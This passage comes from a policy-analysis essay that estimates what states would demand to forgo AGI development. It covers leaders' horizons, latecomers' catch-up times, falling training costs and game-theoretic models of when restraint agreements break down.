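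A promise's legal form also affects whether it outlasts the leader who made it. The online magazine Inkstick notes that treaties have the force of law under later American presidents, at least in theory, while the future of less formal agreements is less certain. The understandings on AI that Trump and Xi reached in 2026 are among the less formal agreements. Even a treaty offers limited protection, since the executive can usually withdraw without asking the legislature.

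### Leaders who look beyond their own time in office

Seven ministers govern Switzerland together. Most of them stay for years, and the presidency rotates among them annually. Applying the formula to the president's one-year term would make Switzerland one of the most impatient countries in the world. If it were a leading state with a ten-year median, the formula implies that a new president would sell permanent restraint for about 7 units, which is implausible given how the country is governed.

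Most leaders probably care at least a little about what happens after they leave. In the running example with a ten-year median, 28 of the state's 70 units come from the chance that AGI arrives while the leader is in office, and 42 from the chance that it arrives later. If the leader gives benefits that come after leaving office half the weight of earlier ones, the price is 28 + 0.5 × 42, or 49. The weight is a guess, but the price should fall between 28, if the leader ignores the later benefits, and 70, if the leader counts them fully.

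If a ruler cares about a party or a dynasty, the relevant s is the chance that it loses power. François Duvalier passed Haiti to his son, and the Chinese Communist Party has outlasted all its past leaders since 1949. Autocratic regimes last roughly twice as long as individual autocrats, and halving the average autocrat's s to 5% would raise the price from 35 to 46 at a ten-year median.

Concern for a legacy could raise or lower the price of restraint. A president with two years left who wanted to be remembered for a treaty that made AI safe would accept less compensation, while one who wanted to be remembered for winning the race would demand more, even if AGI was likely to arrive under a successor.

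Leaders who fear for their country's survival may already want a mutual halt, but a short horizon reduces how much they would give up for it. In the earlier example with a 10% chance of catastrophe, the leading state would give up as many as 10 units for everyone to stop. A leader with an s of 15% who ignored everything after leaving office would give up only 4. Like the discount rate, the horizon changes how much leaders would give up for a halt but not whether they want one, unless the harm would come well after the benefits.

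Institutions that outlast the leader move the price back towards what the state itself would ask. Defence and finance ministries that expect to exist in thirty years have little reason to add s to their discount rates. Legislators face elections too, but many serve for decades, and they do not all leave with the president. The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty, so an American president would need votes from people with longer horizons, some of them in the other party. Those senators may ask for much more than the president would. A payer that wants restraint to last should probably accept the higher price, because some of them will still be in office when the next president considers leaving the treaty.

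## Adjusting for whether a latecomer could still catch up

Every price so far is for a leading state, which would be ready for AGI whenever it arrived. A latecomer has to reach the frontier first. In the running example, this takes five years, and the latecomer gets nothing if AGI arrives elsewhere before then.

With a median arrival time of ten years, there is a 71% chance that AGI does not arrive in the next five. If the latecomer spends those years catching up, it ends up where the leading state is today, with a prospect worth 70 units. At a discount rate of 3%, 70 units in five years are worth about 60 now. A 71% chance of 60 units is worth about 42, which is the latecomer's price for permanent restraint.

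For a catch-up time of G years, the same steps give

V × λ / (λ + r) × e^(−(λ + r)G).

Everything before the exponential is the leading state's price. The exponential is the chance that AGI has not arrived after G years, e^(−λG), multiplied by the discount for waiting that long, e^(−rG).

| Median arrival time | Leading state, r = 3% | Latecomer, r = 3% | Leading state, r = 10% | Latecomer, r = 10% |
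|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92 | 14 | 78 | 8 |
| 5 years | 82 | 35 | 58 | 18 |
| 10 years | 70 | 42 | 41 | 18 |
| 25 years | 48 | 36 | 22 | 11 |
| 50 years | 32 | 25 | 12 | 7 |

As AGI gets closer, the leading state's price keeps rising, while the latecomer's rises and then falls. The latecomer's price peaks where λ(λ + r) = r/G, which is at a median of about 11 years until AGI if the discount rate is 3%, and about 7 years if it is 10%. A slower latecomer's price peaks when AGI is further away. With a catch-up time of 10 years and a 3% discount rate, the peak is at a median of about 17 years.

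If everyone knew when AGI would arrive, the latecomer would have a deadline for starting. With AGI due in exactly ten years, the latecomer could wait up to five years, its catch-up window, and still reach the frontier in time. When the date is uncertain, a late start always has some chance of succeeding, but that chance shrinks the longer the latecomer waits.

A latecomer's price also depends more on the chance that AGI comes late than a leading state's does. Under the earlier mix of forecasts, with a two-year median (65% weight) and a 25-year median (35%), the 25-year forecast accounts for more than half of the latecomer's price of 22 units but only about a fifth of the leading state's 77.

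The formula leaves out the cost of catching up. If the programme cost 2 units a year until the latecomer either caught up or lost the race, the latecomer's price would fall from 42 to 35 at a ten-year median. At a two-year median, a programme costing more than about 6 units a year would not be worth starting. The latecomer's price would then be zero rather than negative, because a government can choose not to start the programme.

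### How far behind the followers are

Most of the evidence on catching up comes from comparisons of AI models, which measure the lag between the leading country reaching a level and another country matching it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months.

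Closing a seven-month lag can take much longer than seven months. China has been making a serious effort for years and is still behind, because the frontier keeps moving. A follower catches up only if it improves faster than the leader. A country seven months behind that improved 12% faster would need nearly five years.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) also assumed a gap of about seven months in July. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) got a similar figure, putting the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in April. CAISI estimated one ability score for each model from its results on test tasks, much as an exam scores students, and checked when American models first reached DeepSeek's score. The best American model it tested had more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task, so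 an eight-month gap meant a large difference in ability.

On the tests DeepSeek chose, the same model was only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results and included some that are not public, so its figure deserves more trust. The difference between the two estimates is also a reason to be careful with companies' claims about later models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that this Chinese model, released in June, was about as capable overall as an American model from the previous December, a lag of six months.

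Estimates of the gap diverged in July, when the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* put the gap at perhaps three to five months, down from six to nine. In *On Kimi K3*, Mowshowitz guessed six months, and at least four. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

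*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly below the newest frontier systems on cyber tasks, so it had not caught up in hacking. A government that wants AGI for its armed forces may care more about that result than about an average over many subjects.

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer. In October, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reported that it scored 55 on a widely used index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, behind only one American model, which scored 58. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (EconoTimes, 2026). New American releases probably explain much of the wider gap, although the two figures may come from different versions of the index.

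Several signs in late November suggested that the gap was widening. New US limits on Chinese access to chips in overseas data centres took effect on the 19th. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Moonshot expects to take a year or more between major releases, instead of its usual six months, if it loses that access completely. Z.ai did not release its next flagship in November as planned, and may now release it in the first quarter of 2027 or later. According to the headline of Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026), the gap could be as long as nine months.

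Half a year seems a fair estimate of the gap in December 2026, with four to nine months as a plausible range. The comparisons cover released models, so the true gap is larger if American companies are holding back stronger ones. Mowshowitz also notes that the months are "denser now". If American models improve 1.9 times as fast as before, as METR estimated for Anthropic's, a six-month lag now represents as much progress as about eleven months did before.

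### How long a newcomer would need

China may be months behind the frontier, but most countries have no company near it. France is a partial exception. In May 2025, a model from the French company Mistral scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as an American model released seven months earlier, though with a wide margin of error. A country with good engineers and access to American chips can therefore follow fairly closely, at least for a while.

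Buildings are unlikely to be the main obstacle for a newcomer. Finke cites a planned construction time of 12 months for the fastest gigawatt-scale data centre, and about four months for the fastest frontier facility built so far. The companies behind these projects already had chips, electricity and experienced contractors, so a newcomer should expect to take longer. Skilled researchers are probably harder to get, since a government cannot commission them the way it can a building.

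Chips are the other constraint, and foreign governments can restrict access to them. Even Europe, which has 5% of the world's AI computing infrastructure, would have to buy a lot of hardware. As a rough guess, a country that can buy chips, hire engineers and start from free models might need a year or two to get close to the frontier, but one that had to develop its own chip industry first could easily need more than ten.

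| Catch-up time | 2-year median | 10-year median | 25-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 63 | 63 | 45 |
| 5 years | 14 | 42 | 36 |
| 10 years | 2 | 26 | 27 |

So a supplier that refuses to sell chips also lowers the buyer's price for restraint. If chip controls added two years to the five in the running example, the price would fall from 42 to 35 at a ten-year median, and by half, from 14 to 7, at a two-year median. Controls have less effect on a government that expects AGI later, because it has time to find another way.

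Using a single average for the catch-up time can badly understate the price when AGI is near. Suppose a latecomer is equally likely to need two years or eight to catch up. With a median AGI timeline of two years, its price is 24 units, compared with 14 if it certainly needed five years, because nearly all the value comes from the chance of catching up quickly. With a ten-year median, the difference is only 2 units.

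### Whether second place is worth anything

The formula assigns no value to coming second, and few other assumptions in the calculation change the price as much. If Chinese companies stayed seven months behind forever, China's price would, oddly, be zero, because they would never reach the frontier. If an AGI that arrived seven months late kept its full value, China's price at a ten-year median would be 69, one unit less than the leading state's.

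People who expect a lasting lead are usually thinking of AI that does AI research. Once AI does most of the work of improving AI, the country with the best system also has the best research staff, so a small lead can grow. The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in the 1960s that a self-improving machine might soon reach abilities people can hardly imagine. Stafford and Trager (2022) cite his argument in *The IAEA Solution*, a preliminary paper on technology races, but add that such rapid progress isn't guaranteed, because each improvement could be much harder than the last.

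METR's estimate suggests that some of this acceleration has begun. If the leader moved at 1.9 times the old speed and the follower at the old speed, the follower would fall behind by another eleven months of progress at the old speed every year. But followers use AI for research too, so the real difference in speed is probably smaller. A feedback loop would also bring the latecomer's deadline forward. If the latecomer had to reach the frontier by the time the loop took off, two years before AGI, its price would fall just as if chip controls had delayed it by two years.

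The opposing argument is that following the leader costs little. Chinese developers make heavy use of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters investigation, describes a 2024 project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that selected about 5,000 answers from an OpenAI model, translated them and produced 10,750 examples for training an Alibaba model. A former Alibaba engineer said distillation is attractive because the developer pays for a difficult answer once and can reuse it repeatedly.

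People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distilling American models. An American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms and data. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports a similar split in September, when US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models while analysts also pointed to other explanations. The delay at Z.ai is some evidence for the official's view, since one person familiar with the matter blamed it partly on better safeguards against distillation.

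Even if the official is right, distillation requires a stronger model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the frontier but is unlikely to take it further. The researchers in Shanghai warned that developers who rely on it too much could become dependent on other people's breakthroughs. Followers also can't distill an AGI that the leader keeps private. Distillation therefore adds little to the price of restraint if only the first AGI has any value, but a lot if the second is valuable too.

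Followers can also download open-weight models, the best of which have trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January 2026, according to Epoch AI. A given capability also gets cheaper every year. This diffusion lowers the price of restraint, as long as the agreement allows a government to keep using foreign models.

Coming second could also be worse than getting nothing, for example if the winner used its AGI to take export markets or threaten other states. The next table shows how each possibility changes the latecomer's price. It assumes a five-year catch-up time, a 3% discount rate and a leading state that continues developing AI. The values of 40 and 50 units are illustrative.

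| What happens if AGI arrives elsewhere first | 2-year median | 10-year median | 25-year median |
|---|---|---|---|
| The latecomer gets nothing | 14 | 42 | 36 |
| Its own programme copies the AGI and gains 40 units | 45 | 53 | 41 |
| It gains 40 units from foreign AI, with or without a programme | 8 | 25 | 22 |
| It loses 50 units unless it has its own AGI | 21 | 64 | 54 |

At a two-year median, the possibility of copying more than triples the price, because the latecomer probably won't reach AGI first and most of what it can hope to gain would come from copying. At a 25-year median, copying adds only 5 units. The dispute over first-mover advantage therefore matters most to negotiators who expect AGI soon.

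The military version of the dispute may depend on nuclear weapons. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, James Fearon argues that AGI would not let a state safely attack a nuclear-armed rival. The attacker would have to find and destroy almost every weapon at the first attempt, without a realistic rehearsal, while the defender could use decoys, move its weapons and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. If he is right, coming second would not leave China or Russia defenceless, however rich the winner became. His argument is much less reassuring for Brazil or Indonesia, which have no nuclear weapons.

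Assigning zero to second place seems too pessimistic for a nuclear power with strong AI companies. For China, the leading state's price is probably a better approximation than zero, although a very fast feedback loop could prove that wrong. Zero is less misleading for a country without an AI industry, because most of what it would get from AGI built elsewhere does not depend on having its own programme.

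### Sharing discoveries to keep a latecomer out

Stafford and Trager argue that a leading state can keep a latecomer out of the race by sharing technology in cases where offering cash would fail. In their model, a leader and a laggard build up knowledge over many periods. In each period, they decide whether to do research, and they can share some of what they have found. Research succeeds at random, and some discoveries harm both sides. Whoever first reaches "transformative AI" gets a large benefit, while the other suffers a loss.

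In the deal they study, the laggard gives up one kind of research and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both can then learn as fast as before at lower cost, because they no longer duplicate each other's discoveries. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes, because the technology it receives has already been tested.

Cash is less reliable than sharing. If the leader pays everything at the start, the laggard can take the money and keep racing. If the leader pays in instalments, it has a reason to stop paying once the laggard is too far behind to be a threat, and a laggard that foresees this will refuse the deal. Sharing avoids this problem because it keeps the laggard close enough to start racing again if the leader breaks its promise.

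In the running example, suppose a latecomer with a ten-year median accepts yearly payments and stops work. After some years its engineers have left, and its catch-up time has doubled from five years to ten. If the forecast is unchanged, the price of its restraint has fallen from 42 to 26, and the payer may want to pay less. Shared technology that kept the catch-up time at five years would keep the price at 42. The leader would have to accept a permanently stronger rival, which makes the leader's promise believable.

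Whether such a deal is possible depends on the size of the gap. When everyday AI advances bring little benefit, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out if it is far enough behind. When those advances are more valuable and the stakes of being first are also high, the two can avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to bargain. Stafford and Trager find that when the rewards of winning are high, the gap must be neither too large nor too small. A laggard that is nearly level presumably has too good a chance of winning to drop out.

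They also find that the deal can survive imperfect monitoring by either side. Measuring whether the leader is sharing enough would still be difficult. They leave that question open but suggest that the leader might hand over all its research up to a certain date.

Stafford and Trager's real-world example is the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons get help with civilian nuclear power. About 40 countries could build such weapons, but only nine have done so. Stafford and Trager think civilian help was an important reason countries such as Egypt and Ukraine gave up the option, but acknowledge that alliances also mattered and that critics blame the help for spreading weapons technology. The same criticism would probably be stronger for AI, because knowledge that improves a hospital's model may also improve a military one.

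In the model, a leader who wants a voluntary agreement may need to keep the latecomer's catch-up time short. But at the end of 2026, American policy was aimed at lengthening China's catch-up time, through the November chip rule and the campaign against distillation.

### Why a state with no chance may still ask for a lot

A state that could never reach the AI frontier gives up nothing by promising not to try, so the essay on Plan A treats paying most countries as a courtesy. But such a state may still fear what another country will do with AGI, and the less able it is to build its own, the more it depends on promises from whoever builds it.

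Suppose again that a latecomer would lose 50 units if another state had AGI and the latecomer did not. A guarantee that prevented the whole loss would be worth 24 units today if the median forecast for AGI were 25 years away, 35 if it were ten years away and 46 if it were two years away. The value of the guarantee keeps rising as AGI approaches, even after the value of trying to catch up has started to fall.

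At a two-year median, the latecomer in the example would want 21 units to give up its programme without any protection. A full guarantee of protection is worth more than twice that to the latecomer, so it would sign without payment and even hand over up to 25 units. At a ten-year median, it would still want 29 units on top of the guarantee, because it has a decent chance of catching up and protecting itself.

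The most complete guarantee is for the leading state to accept restraint too. A leader that intends to build AGI anyway could offer access to its systems, help with defence, inspections or a formal alliance. Doing so could also help protect it from attack. Miles Brundage warns in the RAND collection that a government may feel an "imperative to strike first" if it believes a rival is about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent. Karl Mueller suggests that transparency and technology sharing could make such an attack less attractive, and notes that a government's beliefs about AGI can affect its decision to attack even when they are wrong.

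The guarantee is hard to trust because it has to hold after AGI arrives, when the leading state least needs anyone's cooperation. With a two-year median timeline, a latecomer that gave the guarantee a 50% chance of holding would value it at 23 units, still slightly more than the 21 it wants for giving up its programme. A latecomer that trusted the guarantee less would probably ask for things the leader could not easily take back, such as defensive technology delivered in advance.

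## Estimating how the temptation to break the agreement grows

A state that signed willingly may later renege. It is tempted to do so when it expects to gain more from resuming development than it would lose in payments, sanctions and safety. The expected losses can clearly outweigh the gains at signing but fall below them a few years later, even if nobody has broken a rule in between.

If every state stopped all the relevant work, AGI would come no closer, and each state would face much the same choice every year about whether to break the agreement. But most agreements would stop only some of the work. Factories would keep making better chips and researchers would probably find cheaper methods, so dozens of countries might later be able to afford a project that only two could afford at signing.

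Suppose a breach would give a state a 30% chance of winning the prize of 100 units, and would cost it 15 units in lost payments and sanctions whether or not it succeeded. If the programme itself cost 27 units, the state would expect to lose 12 units by reneging. Now suppose the programme's cost falls to a third of its previous level every year. The state would expect to gain 6 units by reneging after one year, 12 after two and 14 after three. (These figures are illustrative, and they ignore discounting and the danger of AGI.)

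The gain levels off at 15 units because the programme's cost can't fall below zero. High costs therefore protect this agreement for only about six months, until the programme costs 15 units. After that, the state will keep its promise only if it has more than 15 units to lose, and eventually it would need to have about 30 to lose.

### How quickly the cost falls

The cost of building an AI system depends on how much computation it takes and on the price of that computation. Most of the research concerns the amount of computation, which falls as developers find better algorithms and training data.

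*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares three estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. Epoch AI found that the computation needed to train a model to a given level halved about every eight months. Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about fourfold a year, which would halve the computation needed every six months. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates an improvement of about threefold a year, or a halving every seven and a half months.

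The three figures agree well, though they measure slightly different things. *The Price of Progress* measures the price of running a finished model on standard tests, while Epoch AI's figure is about training. The price of a given test result fell five- to tenfold a year. To find the part due to algorithms, the paper looked only at open models, where competition should have less effect on the trend, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. That left the factor of three. Hardware and competition together would account for very roughly another factor of two or three, so hardware alone has probably contributed less than algorithms.

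Other estimates of efficiency growth are higher. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that estimates gains of two- to sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, though the estimate is very uncertain.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives the highest figure. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. An average of these trends, weighted by the writer's judgement, gives a 60-fold improvement per year, while the median trend gives 16-fold. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the choice of average changes the answer by a factor of almost four.

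The table shows how long each rate would take to reduce the cost of a $100 billion project to $1 billion.

| Yearly improvement | Where the rate comes from | Years until the project costs $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | Low end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 6.6 |
| 3-fold | *The Price of Progress* | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | High end in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2.6 |
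| 16-fold | MIRI, median trend | 1.7 |
| 60-fold | MIRI, weighted average | 1.1 |

If the cost falls threefold each year, it drops from $100 billion to $1 billion in ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. Very few governments could spend $100 billion on a single AI project, but dozens could spend $1 billion. After another 4.2 years the cost would be $10 million, which a university or a rich individual could afford. Cheaper hardware would shorten these times. If a dollar also bought an illustrative 30% more computation each year, the cost would fall 3.9-fold a year and reach $1 billion after 3.4 years.

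All these rates describe how fast it gets cheaper to match an ability that some model already has. Nobody has built AGI, so nobody knows what the first one will cost or whether that cost is falling at the same rate. Some of the fastest rates may also depend on distillation from stronger models. About threefold a year seems a reasonable central assumption for training, though the true rate could easily be twice as high.

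The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing too, at a rate of 2.5-fold a year according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (updated November 2026). If the computation needed for a given ability also falls by two-thirds each year, the share of new chips it requires falls 7.5-fold a year. A project that would take 10% of a quarter's chips today would take about 0.2% in two years. Inspectors would therefore have to account for a growing share of the world's chips to rule out the same project.

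### Why compute limits have to fall

The MIRI draft caps training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP and starts monitoring them at 10²² FLOP. If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, then in 4.2 years a developer could train a model as capable as today's 10²⁴ FLOP models in a run small enough that nobody has to approve it.

*The Closing Window* (2026) separates this into two problems. On monitored clusters of chips, the authorities can lower the limit as training becomes more efficient. This works, but it is unwelcome because members lose computation they were using legally. Small unmonitored clusters are harder to deal with. Scher and colleagues calculate that the smallest cluster inspectors need to watch would also shrink threefold a year. After about two and a half years, a single H100 chip could do the work of the 16 that their draft allows outside monitored facilities.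 Eventually ordinary home computers would be powerful enough to need monitoring. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor them, and think it would be wrong to try.

A fixed limit therefore becomes looser every year, and lowering it on schedule requires more restraint each year. A state that agreed to 10²⁴ FLOP might find after three years that the equivalent limit was about 4 × 10²² FLOP. If its companies had built products around the old limit, its reservation price would rise just as inspectors asked it to accept a lower one.

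A restraint agreement might slow the trend that makes breaking it more tempting. Scher and colleagues would restrict the research behind that trend and check compliance through interviews and whistleblower protections. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be a sign of forbidden research.

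Even without research restrictions, a limit on computation could slow progress in algorithms. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that most of the measured improvement between 2017 and 2023 could have come from two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the switch from an older type of neural network, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all large language models now use. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The computation used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, so these two changes appeared to produce steady yearly improvement even though researchers had made each only once.

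In a hypothetical example from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, a new algorithm is twice as efficient as the old one in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and a thousand times as efficient at 10²⁵. If nobody could train above 10²⁴, the last and largest part of that gain would never appear. If a limit halved the yearly improvement from threefold to 1.5-fold, the cost of the $100 billion project would take 11 years instead of four to fall to $1 billion.

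This is a good argument for expecting some slowdown, but negotiators shouldn't rely on it heavily. The evidence is partly extrapolated from smaller experiments, and it stops in 2023. A limit on training also still allows existing models to be used for research, unless the agreement restricts that too. Scher and colleagues warn that AI able to automate much of AI development could find more efficient algorithms and make up for a shortage of hardware. They also mention sudden advances. By one estimate, the transformer alone reduced the necessary computation 7.2-fold, about two years of progress at the usual rate.

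Scale-dependent algorithms also make a breach more rewarding. If some improvements work well only in very large training runs, states that comply with the limit miss out on them and progress more slowly, while the first state to ignore the limit gets years of them at once.

### Whether a near AGI weakens restraint

Abraham and colleagues use a repeated game to show how to calculate when two countries will keep holding back. In each round, each country chooses either to develop AI at a baseline speed and spend more effort on reducing risk, or to accelerate. Both countries continue towards AGI whichever they choose, so the model fits an agreement to limit speed better than an agreement to halt. The next table defines the symbols and gives illustrative values.

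| Letter | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round | Depends on the forecast |
| A | Payoff to the country that gets AGI first | 100 |
| B | Payoff to the other country | 20 |
| x | Chance that a country at baseline speed gets AGI first if its rival accelerates (always below 0.5) | 0.25 |
| c | Harm to each country if AGI arrives after either one has accelerated | 10 or 30 |
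| C | Each country's return in a round without AGI if both hold back | Compared with F |
| F | A country's return in such a round if it accelerates alone | Compared with C |

If each country picks one speed and keeps to it, mutual restraint holds when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

The expression (0.5 − x)(A − B) is what a country gains by accelerating alone. In the example, accelerating raises its chance of being first from 50% to 75%, and being first is worth 80 units more than being second, so the gain is 20 units. Subtracting the shared harm c gives the net gain on the day AGI arrives. The factor (1 − p) / p compares the chance that AGI arrives in a round with the chance that it doesn't. The right-hand side is the advantage of holding back in the rounds before AGI.

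Accelerating yields a net gain of 10 units if the shared harm is 10 units, and a net loss of 10 if the shared harm is 30. The table shows the result for one-year rounds.

| Median arrival time | p | If c = 10, C must exceed F by more than | If c = 30, F can exceed C by up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 0.97 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 10 years | 0.93 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 2 years | 0.71 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

The last two columns show that a nearer AGI makes restraint harder to keep when the harm is small and easier when it is large. In the small-harm case, paying each country that holds back would raise C, but if C and F were otherwise equal, the payment would have to rise from 0.7 to 4.1 units a year as the median fell from ten years to two. In the large-harm case, each country could resist up to 4.1 extra units a year from acceleration when AGI is two years away, compared with 0.7 when it is ten years away.

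Abraham and colleagues list a high p among the conditions that make cooperation easier, but this is true only if the gain from accelerating exceeds the shared harm. Otherwise a high p makes cooperation harder, because distant danger has less influence on what the countries do this year. So whether shorter timelines will strain an agreement depends on whether its members think a race is worth the risk. As AGI approaches, governments that don't take the danger seriously will find their promises harder to keep, while governments that fear it may find them easier to keep.

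The calculation changes if the countries can respond to each other. In a second version of the game, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. A breach now gives a country an advantage for one round only, but exposes it to the shared harm whenever AGI arrives. If returns before AGI are the same at either speed, a breach pays only when

(1 − p) × (0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

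With a harm of 10 units and a one-year round, the left-hand side is 1.3 at a ten-year median and 5.9 at a two-year median. Both are below 10, so the threat of retaliation sustains an agreement that would otherwise need payments. A breach would be worthwhile only if AGI had more than a 50% chance of arriving within the round.

A round is in effect the time a rival needs to notice a breach and react. With a two-year median, a country would have to accelerate for more than two years before its rival responded, while six months would be enough with a six-month median. Inspections that are fast enough today could therefore become too slow if the median shortens. Secret development is the main danger, since an open breach warns the rival immediately.

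The model assumes that p is the same at either speed, so accelerating changes who gets AGI first and how dangerous it is, but not when it arrives. In reality, a country that broke a speed limit would probably reach AGI sooner, leaving its rival less time to respond. The model leaves out this reason to accelerate, so these figures overstate the margin of safety.

### How good the odds of winning have to be

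Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, approach the problem from the odds of winning. They study agreements that rely on security hardware in AI chips, which could prove how the chips are being used or block forbidden uses. In their model, each of two powers can keep the agreement or secretly break it, and once the other side detects a breach, both race without limits. Neither power wants to break the agreement first if

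U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) × P(W|D) < 1.

U(W) is the value of winning the race, on a scale where continued cooperation is worth 1 and both losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. P(doom) is the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in a catastrophe for both sides. P(W|D) is the probability that a state would win the race if it broke the agreement first.

Aarne and Petrie suggest a U(W) of at most 1.5 and a P(doom) of at least 10%. A state would then need more than a 74% chance of winning to gain by breaking the agreement, since 1 / (1.5 × 0.9) is 0.74. They think inspectors could plausibly detect a breach early enough to keep the chance below that. With immediate detection, it would be close to 50%.

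The value of 1.5 for U(W) is a compromise between two views of what states want. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might put U(W) between 2 and 10, depending on how much it already had. A state that mainly wanted to keep its current position would put it near 1. The 10% comes partly from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median estimate of the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction was at least 5%. Aarne and Petrie use a higher figure because the survey estimate allowed for international cooperation, while theirs assumes an uncontrolled race.

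The result depends heavily on U(W), the value of winning. If winning is worth twice as much as cooperating, the critical odds fall from 74% to 56%, and a modest head start could justify a breach. A P(doom) of 33% would raise the critical odds back to about 75%.

The first of the two thresholds in their appendix is wrong. In the printed version, cooperation is stable whatever the odds of winning if P(doom) exceeds 1 / U(W). The correct threshold is 1 − 1 / U(W), because a state certain to win would lose by reneging only if U(W) × (1 − P(doom)) were below 1. At a U(W) of 1.5, the threshold should be 33% rather than the printed 67%, so the error makes the agreement look more fragile than it is. At a U(W) of 4, it should be 75% rather than the printed 25%. A government relying on the printed rule might then feel safe with a P(doom) of 30%, although a rival with better than a 36% chance of winning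 would gain by reneging.

Aarne and Petrie point out a more basic weakness, which is that states would surely rather lose to a rival than be destroyed by AI. If losing has a value of 0.3 instead of zero and their other figures stay the same, the critical odds fall from 74% to about 68%. Reneging becomes more attractive because a failed attempt is less damaging.

AGI's arrival date affects the odds, although the condition doesn't include a date. A three-month head start could decide the race if AGI is six months away, but it matters little if AGI is ten years away and the rival has time to recover. Falling costs also increase the temptation to break the agreement, since a cheaper project is probably harder to detect early.

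The type of agreement also affects the odds. If inspectors can only observe how members use their chips, a breach is easy to start, but the other side can respond quickly because it also has plenty of unrestricted chips. The danger is a sudden race in which both sides use all their chips at once. If the chips block forbidden training, a breach is much harder, but a state that found a flaw in the hardware could gain a large lead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Aarne and Petrie think this could make states reluctant to accept the stricter system.

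The same inequality can be used to check whether a leading state would sign at all. If it has an 80% chance of winning, racing is worth 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 1.08, slightly more than the 1 it would get from an equal agreement. The other side could offer concessions worth 0.08 to make up the difference. If the leading state put P(doom) at 17% instead of 10%, it would need no concessions.

### Estimating the chance of collapse

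States sometimes break agreements because they calculate that they would gain, but agreements can also break down when states misread each other, change governments or quarrel about other things. An overall estimate of the breakdown rate, h, has to include all of these causes.

In one of the few numerical estimates, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A about a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years, according to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. Individual authors give the plan only a 3% to 15% chance of being adopted at all. The group describes the plan's effects, but not its adoption, as predictions, so the 48% figure is meant as a forecast.

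A 50% chance of breakdown over ten years means a constant rate of about 7% a year. This estimate is a judgement, because no comparable agreement has ever existed. A seriously impaired agreement might still restrain its members to some extent, so the rate of complete collapse should be lower.

On the other hand, Plan A might be unusually fragile because it would deliberately leave the American and Chinese data centres open to destruction, so that neither country could safely return to racing. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, objects that the plan has no procedure for settling a dispute before it leads to that destruction. In one episode of the scenario, the two presidents argue over a new training method until one gives way. The critique adds that a country less dependent on AI could trigger the destruction simply to weaken its rival. Radar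 can detect missiles, but governments would have to rely on experts, who often disagree, to tell them that a dangerous AI project was under way.

One of the scenario's authors replied that even a loosely structured deal would be better than the present situation, and invited better proposals. That may be right, but it doesn't answer the objection that the deal would be fragile. A working procedure for resolving disputes would probably lower h, so it would be worth money to whoever is paying for restraint.

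A constant rate also leaves out the growth in temptation. Suppose the breakdown rate starts at 2% a year and rises by one percentage point every year. The chance of collapse in the first ten years is again 50%, but if the agreement survives, the chance in the next ten is 82%, compared with 50% at the constant rate. A good record in the early years would therefore be weak evidence that the agreement was safe.

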